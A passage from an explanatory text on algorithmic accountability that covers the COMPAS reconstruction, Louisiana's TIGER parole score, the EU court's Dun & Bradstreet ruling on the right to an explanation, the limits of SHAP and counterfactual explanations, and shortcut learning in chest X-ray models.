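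The violence score falls with age along a curve that is steep for young people and flatter for older ones. Before its conversion to the 1–10 scale, the score falls by an estimated 0.205 per year up to about age 22, 0.070 from then until about 35, 0.040 until about 48, and 0.026 after that. Going from 18 to 21 therefore lowers the score by about as much as 24 years do after the age of 48.

The estimate for the violence score is based on only 92 people and assumes that some of them gave the most favorable answers to questions missing from the data. Still, the company's reply made the estimate more believable. Its researchers called the equation in the guide a "clearly informal" description and said that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" Working only from scores and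 public records, they seem to have found a mistake in the official account of the formula.

They had less success with criminal history. After they subtracted the effect of age, a person's past charges explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in scores, so they concluded that COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history. The company then pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship. Their first conclusion may therefore have come from a wrong guess about an input, much like the mistake they had found in ProPublica's work.

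They also found people with long records and very low scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, had a violence score of 1. They suspected that staff had entered some information incorrectly or left it out, but without the formula and the completed questionnaire they could not tell an error from a correct result.

### How age can look like race

ProPublica's regression grouped people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated age as having the same effect on everyone in a band. Suppose a score doesn't use race and flags everyone under 30. The middle band has ten Black and ten white defendants, and six of the Black defendants but only three of the white ones are under 30. The score then flags 60% of the Black defendants in that band and 30% of the white defendants.

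An analyst who compares people within the band will find Black defendants twice as likely to get a high score, even "controlling for age". This apparent effect of race comes entirely from the choice of bands. The score flags everybody below 30 and nobody above it, so the effect disappears if the analyst splits the band at that age.

This could have happened in Broward County, where the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Older people's lower scores would then appear partly as lower scores for white people. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), a draft of Rudin, Wang and Coker's article, wrongly stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version describes the three bands correctly. Rudin, Wang and Coker say they could find the flaw in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica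 had made its data and code public.

To look for an effect of race more directly, they subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race improved the predictions very little. For the general score, one method's typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They hypothesized that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

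That is reasonable, but in all eight comparisons they report, the error was slightly smaller with race than without it. That pattern could come from a proxy in the formula, such as the question about finding a job, or from gaps in the criminal records. Neither ProPublica's regression nor the reconstruction establishes whether race or a proxy affected the scores.

Unequal error rates do not show that COMPAS uses race, because a formula without race can also produce them. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. False alarms were about 10 percentage points more common among Black defendants, and missed arrests were about 10 points more common among white defendants. The gap in false alarms for COMPAS was about twice as large, so this crude age rule does not reproduce it.

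A tester with access to the software could have changed only the answer about finding a job and checked whether the score changed. Anyone with the weights and the subscales could have calculated that answer's effect. The researchers had neither and worked only from records of people who differed in many ways at once. According to their 2020 rejoinder, the company was by then trying to make its model public under a patent.

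### Louisiana's fixed factors

In Louisiana, people know what goes into the score that controls parole, but prisoners denied release because of it can do almost nothing to change it. The state prison department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the score, called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant, to identify prisoners who needed classes, counseling or job training. The parole board began to consider it in 2018. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners with a low-risk TIGER score can have a parole hearing.

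ProPublica and the news site Verite reported in 2025 that most of the factors in the TIGER score come from a prisoner's past, including the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. Nothing a prisoner does to rehabilitate himself counts. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, the state told him that his TIGER score put him at moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible for parole. A parole violation from decades earlier, for drinking and staying out after curfew, counted heavily against him.

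A counterfactual test would be of little use to Alexander. It might show that he would have been eligible if he had kept his curfew in the 1990s, but he can't change that now. A list of factors also doesn't give the formula, and he told the reporters that prisoners had no idea how the state came up with the scores.

Before the law changed, the board could weigh other evidence against the score. In 2021 it unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal history, after a warden praised his work in prison. Allen has since stayed sober and works as a truck driver. One success doesn't show that the score is inaccurate, since a moderate rating implies that many people with it will not reoffend. But the board can no longer consider evidence like the warden's praise for prisoners with that rating. Wisconsin forbids judges to let a COMPAS score determine whether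 someone goes to prison, while Louisiana uses TIGER to determine who may apply for parole. Seven experts consulted by the reporters said no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population.

About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The law also required a unanimous vote and longer clean disciplinary records, so TIGER does not account for the whole drop.

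By May 2026 the governor was asking for 688 more beds at the state's largest prison (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). The Crime and Justice Institute, a nonpartisan research group, predicts that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require an estimated $2 billion in new prisons. The governor's office has dismissed such concerns.

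## A refused phone contract in Vienna: explaining one automated refusal

Eric Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score, but not the formula. European Union law entitles people to know more when software alone makes an important decision about them. The extent of that right became clear only in 2025, after a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### From a credit check to the EU's highest court

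An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), refers to her only as CK. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

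D&B had given CK a score and little explanation beyond saying that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Knowing that the weights are equal doesn't explain a refusal. Suppose a score is the average of four factors, each rated from 0 to 100, and applicants need at least 50. An applicant with four ratings of 45 would fall short, and so would one with three ratings of 60 and one of 10. The weights are the same for both, but the second applicant has one very low rating and would want to know which it was.

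The information also seemed wrong. The score D&B disclosed showed CK had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the law by neither explaining the assessment nor adequately justifying its failure to do so. CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had provided no further information since the ruling. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B should hand over. The expert listed the personal data that D&B had used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores that the same formula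 had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer.

In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether CK was entitled to all this.

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether the regulation provides a full right to an explanation or only a very limited right to be informed.

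On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced in their case. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision and give their view of it, and the court reasoned that they can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

D&B must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how D&B used them. A complex system does not excuse a company from this duty. A bare formula does not meet the requirement, and neither does a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A rejected job applicant who was given the 177 parameters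 of the larger screening network described earlier would have the whole rule and still not know why the network rejected them.

The court suggested that the Vienna court could find the requirement met if D&B told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the good score and the bad one had come from different assessments, D&B would also have to explain the difference.

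If D&B claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see by weighing her rights against the company's. Austrian law had, as a general rule, ruled out access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the trade body for financial service providers to the ruling.

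CK may be able to understand an explanation without being able to check it. In the Arkansas case, Brant Fries found the mistake in Ethel Jacobs's hours by working through the full written rules, which a short summary would not have let him do. The expert's list was designed for checking the decision, but the Court of Justice was mainly concerned that CK could understand it. Under the Court's ruling, much of the checking may fall to regulators and judges, since they are the ones who can see the protected details.

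The United States has no general right of this kind, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes narrower ones. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023, the federal consumer finance regulator said a lender could not avoid this duty by claiming its model was too complex to explain. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. Starting in January 2027, Colorado will require explanations of consequential automated decisions.

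### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also lets people ask the organization that made a decision to explain the decision's main elements and the role an AI system played in it. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment and hiring, and the person must consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

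According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Springlex's *Right to explanation of decision* (2024), the right covers decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. It could therefore help someone whose application a bank clerk rejected after looking at a score, a case the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions might not cover. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

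It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* as originally adopted, Article 86 applied from the general start date of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers amended the Act that summer. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the general date did not change, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the start date for high-risk systems of this kind moved to 2 December 2027. The right may therefore already be in force, but a company could argue that nobody can invoke it until the rules for the systems it covers take effect in December 2027.

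### Naming a change that would reverse the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had proposed an idea for the GDPR similar to the Court of Justice's suggestion. A counterfactual explanation describes a case that is close to the applicant's own but gets a different decision, such as "You would have got the contract if you had paid last year's electricity bill on time." If *x* is the applicant's data, *f(x)* is the model's score and *t* is the score needed for approval, the explanation is a nearby *x′* for which *f(x′)* is at least *t*. A company can find one by altering the application and running the model again, so black-box access is enough.

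A single refusal usually has several such explanations. The company could truthfully cite either the employment gap or the missing referral to the applicant whom the three-field job screener rejected, but the applicant can still change only the missing referral. The choice of closest case also depends on how the company compares different kinds of change, such as an extra €1,000 of income and an extra year of age.

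A correct counterfactual can still mislead people. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She earns $5,000 more a year, saves it all, and applies again at 34 with $14,000. But the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and exactly $14,000. She has assumed that a higher income can't hurt and that being two years older won't matter, and either assumption could be false if the model is complicated enough.

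Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in a precise mathematical sense, if it holds only at a single point and the same change would not work for similar applicants. They want companies to state the range within which each explanation holds. Their sample "explanation card", for a decision tree trained on German credit records, tells an applicant to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds that this will work only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few people would guess, and that a new job or another dependant could also change the result.

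A company can read such a range directly from the rules of a small decision tree. To find one for a large network, it would have to test many nearby cases, and it might still miss an exception.

### Dividing a refusal between two facts

A company can use feature attribution instead of naming a change. This method gives each fact about an applicant a share of the credit or blame for the result. The most widely used version, SHAP, is based on Shapley values from game theory. Attribution methods applied to images produce heatmaps like those that often accompany AI readings of X-rays.

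To calculate a Shapley value, start with an applicant who has nothing against them and add the real applicant's facts one at a time. Record how much the output changes when each fact is added, then average over every possible order. For *n* facts, the formula is:

```
share of fact i = sum of  |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]
                  over every set S of the other facts
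```

Here f(S) is the model's output when only the facts in S count against the applicant, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before fact i.

Suppose a phone company holds two facts against an applicant, a missed payment and a recent move. Its model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. It might refuse people only if both facts apply, or it might refuse them if either one does:

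| Facts against the applicant | Refuse only if both apply | Refuse if either applies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 1 |
| Recent move | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two facts can come in only two orders, so each bracket in the formula gets a weight of ½. If the company requires both facts for a refusal, the missed payment changes nothing when it comes first and causes the refusal when it comes second. Its share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If either fact is enough, the missed payment causes the refusal when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so its share is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5. By the same reasoning, the recent move gets 0.5 under both rules.

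Two applicants with both facts against them could therefore receive identical explanations from companies with different rules. If the company refuses only when both facts are present, settling the missed payment is enough to get the contract. If either fact is enough for a refusal, the applicant would also have to wait until the move no longer counted as recent. The shares don't show which rule the company uses, but running the model again without the missed payment would.

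These numbers come from comparing the applicant with a spotless one, whereas SHAP normally uses the average applicant. If half of all applicants have missed a payment and, independently, half have moved recently, each fact gets 0.375 under the rule that requires both for a refusal and 0.125 under the rule that requires only one. Someone who sees only one set of shares still can't tell how many facts need to change. They may even be misled, because the shares are smaller under the rule where both facts must change.

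For 20 yes/no fields, the exact calculation would involve more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

### Different methods, different reasons

Many methods attribute a decision to features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan denial, where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

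The researchers measured the disagreement by comparing six methods on four datasets. One was a version of SHAP. Another, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question. The other four normally require access to the inside of the model because they use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with small changes in each input.

One test used a neural network trained to imitate COMPAS's high and low ratings from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six explanation methods, the two methods' rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German loan applications with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where each word counted as a feature.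 But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about photographs when both divided them into the same large patches.

The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen people who work with machine learning and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or said they did not know.

The methods can rank the facts differently without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, for example, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. But a refused applicant is likely to see only one list, chosen by the company, and may take it to be the list of reasons.

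### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether attributions can answer the kinds of questions applicants have, such as whether a higher income would help. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the share it would have got on its own.

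Two lenders might use models that consider only income. Both give an applicant a refusal score of 0.7, and at both the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires income's share to be the whole difference, 0.2, at both lenders. Yet if the applicant earned slightly more, one lender's refusal score may fall while the other's rises. The share is the same because it depends on the average over everyone else, not just on how the score changes near this applicant's income.

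Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features, if the type of model is flexible enough. For any share and any behavior near the applicant, some such model has both. So no test based on the shares alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether more income would help or hurt.

This result is about the worst case, and real lenders may use much simpler models. In a plain weighted sum, for example, the shares do show whether each feature raises or lowers the score. So the researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and compared what the methods implied with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but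 not on images, and there was no way to know in advance when they would work.

Their remedy is to test the model directly by running it many times with changed inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with five runs. The method needs this limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise a sharp jump could lie between any two tested points.

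Newer work gives more reasons for caution. Günther and colleagues trained a model to predict heart disease and plotted SHAP values for age among similar patients. The plot seemed to show that risk rose with age. But when they changed one patient's age in the model and nothing else, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age had also altered the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age left those out. Günther and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues as evidence that someone who wants to hide what a model does can manipulate its SHAP values.

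Retraining a model can also change which features seem to drive its decisions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained the same kind of model from a different random start and found that SHAP's ranking of features was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. This tends to happen when two features carry much the same information. In their example, SHAP may rank income first after one training run of a lender's model and the ratio of debt to income first after another, so the reason the lender gives for a refusal could depend on chance.

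That finding matters less to someone in CK's position than it might seem, because Caraker and colleagues rank features by their importance to a model as a whole, not to one person's result. The retrained models may also use different features, in which case each ranking could be right about its own model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values from at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. This would help a researcher learn which features tend to matter. But CK needs to know about the one model that assessed her, and an average over other models could give her the wrong reason.

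### How far an explanation can help

Wachter and colleagues name three purposes for an explanation: to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. None of these requires an account of the whole model. The impossibility results apply to attributions and don't rule out counterfactuals, which make narrow claims that anyone who can run the model can check. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests, and in the phone company example one extra run of the model is enough to tell the two rules apart.

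CK has a better chance of using such a test than Glenn Rodríguez, who couldn't show that the mistake in his COMPAS form mattered. The GDPR lets her see the data D&B holds about her and have any errors corrected, and a counterfactual could tell her whether a particular error had cost her the contract. The counterfactual would be less useful if D&B chose a change she couldn't make, or left out the conditions under which it would work. Explanation cards are meant to prevent the second problem, but Günther and colleagues leave to future research whether the cards reduce misunderstandings among real users.

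Someone also has to check that the explanation describes the real system. CK could not have known from the excellent score disclosed to her alone that a different assessment had led to the refusal. Data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need for their work, so they could run the changed application themselves instead of relying on D&B to report the result.

A counterfactual that gives an applicant nothing to fix may still help them contest the decision. The Vienna court's expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the personal data that D&B should disclose. If D&B had to tell CK that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she could not use that to improve her next application, but she would have strong grounds for a complaint.

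## Chest X-ray models: right answers for the wrong reasons

D&B scored CK on named facts, such as her address and date of birth, so a court could ask how each one affected her score. But many networks take a chest X-ray as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, none of which means anything by itself. To find out why a network reports pneumonia, researchers have to think of possible reasons and test them. Several teams have found networks that got the right answer from something other than the patient's lungs.

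### Two hospitals with different pneumonia rates

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a standard image-recognition network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on X-rays kept out of training.

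They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
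| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients but, oddly, 0.931 when the researchers mixed the two groups.

The explanation lies in the pneumonia rates, which were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, or 91.5%. NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 without it, or 79.9%. Pick one X-ray of each kind at random:

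```
sick from Mount Sinai, healthy from NIH (right order):
    0.915 × 0.799                 = 0.731
both from the same hospital (a tie, which counts half):
    0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252
AUC = 0.731 + 0.252 / 2           = 0.857
```

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 from this rule on their test images. That is higher than either single-hospital network scored on patients from its own hospital, although the rule would score exactly 0.5 within any one hospital.

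To use the rule, a network has to recognize the hospital. The researchers trained another network to do only that, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. A network could still have identified the hospital with the token covered, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

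This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital an X-ray came from, so the researchers tested that by varying each hospital's pneumonia rate in the training data. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score for the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The network relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

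The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The network trained on the pooled data also scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network. The shortcut clearly inflated the test score, but harm to new patients is harder to establish.

Anyone who compared the two hospitals' pneumonia rates before training began could have foreseen this risk. Reading the source code would not have revealed it, because the network was a published design, DenseNet-121, and the same code trained every version. But only the experiments could show what the network did with the data.

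### COVID detectors and left-right markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a training set of this kind. The COVID images came from a public collection of 408, gathered from journal articles and websites, and the negative images came from the same NIH hospital as in the pneumonia study. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

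The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region. These networks also did poorly on outside data.

A drop like this can occur even when a model has learned real signs of disease. For example, journals may prefer to print X-rays with unusually clear signs, which would make the Spanish cases harder. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish case as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID, and the drop remained.

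They also ran counterfactual tests by altering individual images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID X-ray and a negative one, the network's predicted odds of COVID for the negative X-ray rose about a million-fold. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only about four raised the odds more. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where the COVID images tended to have them, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

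The networks could learn real signs of disease too. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image generator to turn negative X-rays into convincing COVID-positive ones. It clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed markers and borders. They concluded that real disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They attributed the half of the performance lost in Spain to shortcuts and suspected that shortcuts also explained part of what remained. For example, a network can recognize a patient's sex from X-rays at almost any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID at both the training and test hospitals, using sex will improve its score at both.

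Testing a model on data from other hospitals cannot reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube in the chest. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then perform well at many hospitals and still miss emergency department patients who need a tube but don't have one yet.

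Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used detectors that each test whether one property of the images, such as sharpness or contrast, predicts the COVID label. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset can pass these tests and still contain a shortcut that nobody has built a detector for.

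### Race, beer and refried beans

Another way to find out what a network can extract from images is to train it to predict a different label from them. Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on X-rays from the same dataset as their training images and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other datasets. Unlike the COVID detectors, these networks also performed well on outside data.

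The researchers could not find the source of the information about race. A model that predicted race from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, one that used only diagnoses scored 0.61 at best, and one that combined age, sex, disease and body build scored 0.65. Networks still predicted race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the score fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the diagnosis-only model suggests, though balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which can also lower a score.

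*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported a different result with ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted race less accurately, did not transfer well to another institution, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

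None of this shows that a network trained to find disease uses race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but that goes beyond their experiments, which trained networks to predict race and made no new measurements of disparities in diagnosis. The direct test would be to change the feature that indicates race in an X-ray, leave the disease alone and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody can do that until someone finds the feature. For the same reason, a developer can't remove race from an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups instead.

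According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained a small standard network on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients consumed beer or refried beans. No X-ray should reveal either habit, but Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The beer score is close to the 0.75 that the NIH pneumonia network reached at its own hospital.

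Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes such results to clues like the clinic and the X-ray equipment. Networks could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and when the researchers blocked one clue, the networks learned to use another. Part of the signal may also come from real differences between patients. If a network can tell a patient's sex from a knee X-ray, and men drink more beer than women, it will predict beer drinking better than chance. The absurd label made the problem obvious here, but a researcher who got 0.73 for a plausible label, such as future knee pain, might well have reported it as a discovery.

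### What a heatmap measures

An obvious way to check whether a model relied on a metal token in the corner is to make a heatmap, which colors the picture to show which parts affected the output. Like Shapley values, heatmaps are a form of feature attribution. The simplest version colors each pixel by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel.

Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, works with larger regions. An image-recognition network contains many pattern detectors, and the last layer of detectors in DenseNet-121 produces a 7 × 7 grid of activations for each pattern, indicating roughly where in the picture it occurs. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average rate at which the output rises with the numbers in that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the result over the X-ray. With two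 patterns and a 2 × 2 grid, the calculation might look like this:

```
pattern 1 (weight 2)     pattern 2 (weight −1)     heatmap
      0   3                    2   0                0   6
      1   0                    0   1                2   0
```

The top right cell is 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6, so the top right of the picture gets the strongest color. The top left cell is 2 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, which becomes zero.

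A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not why. A highlighted corner might be due to the marker or to the shoulder beneath it, and a highlighted lung might be due to pneumonia or to the sharpness of the image. Location is even less informative when the clue is spread across the image, as it seems to be when models predict race. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heatmaps had highlighted, their networks still scored at least 0.67.

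### The tests that heatmaps failed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, destroying what it had learned. A heatmap that describes the network should then change completely, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same.

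For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. Its heatmaps should look nothing like those of a network trained on the correct labels, but Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered. They compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

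Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its numbers changed a great deal when the researchers randomized the network, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

Passing these tests shows only that a heatmap depends on the model. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines, to show how closely human experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the first outlines was on average 27% lower than the second group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. It beat the second group on two conditions. The network was excellent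 at detecting support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heatmap is at fault when a heatmap disagrees with radiologists. If a network detects a device from something else in the image, an accurate heatmap should not highlight the device. Agreement with radiologists therefore tests whether a heatmap is plausible, but a plausible heatmap may not show what the network used.

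Researchers still use that test. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a lung-disease classifier, reports that clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 of its Grad-CAM heatmaps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the score doesn't cover its mistakes, where a doctor would most need a warning. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist quoted in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, says that people look at the pretty pictures and pick the one they wanted to see. Even the refried-bean network came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls spurious.

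DeGrave and colleagues made better use of heatmaps by using them to identify what might be influencing the model. The heatmaps often highlighted markers and shoulders, but the researchers got their evidence that these affected the output by altering the images.

### Newer models

Developers now often build tools for particular tasks by adapting a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to many of the tools built on it.

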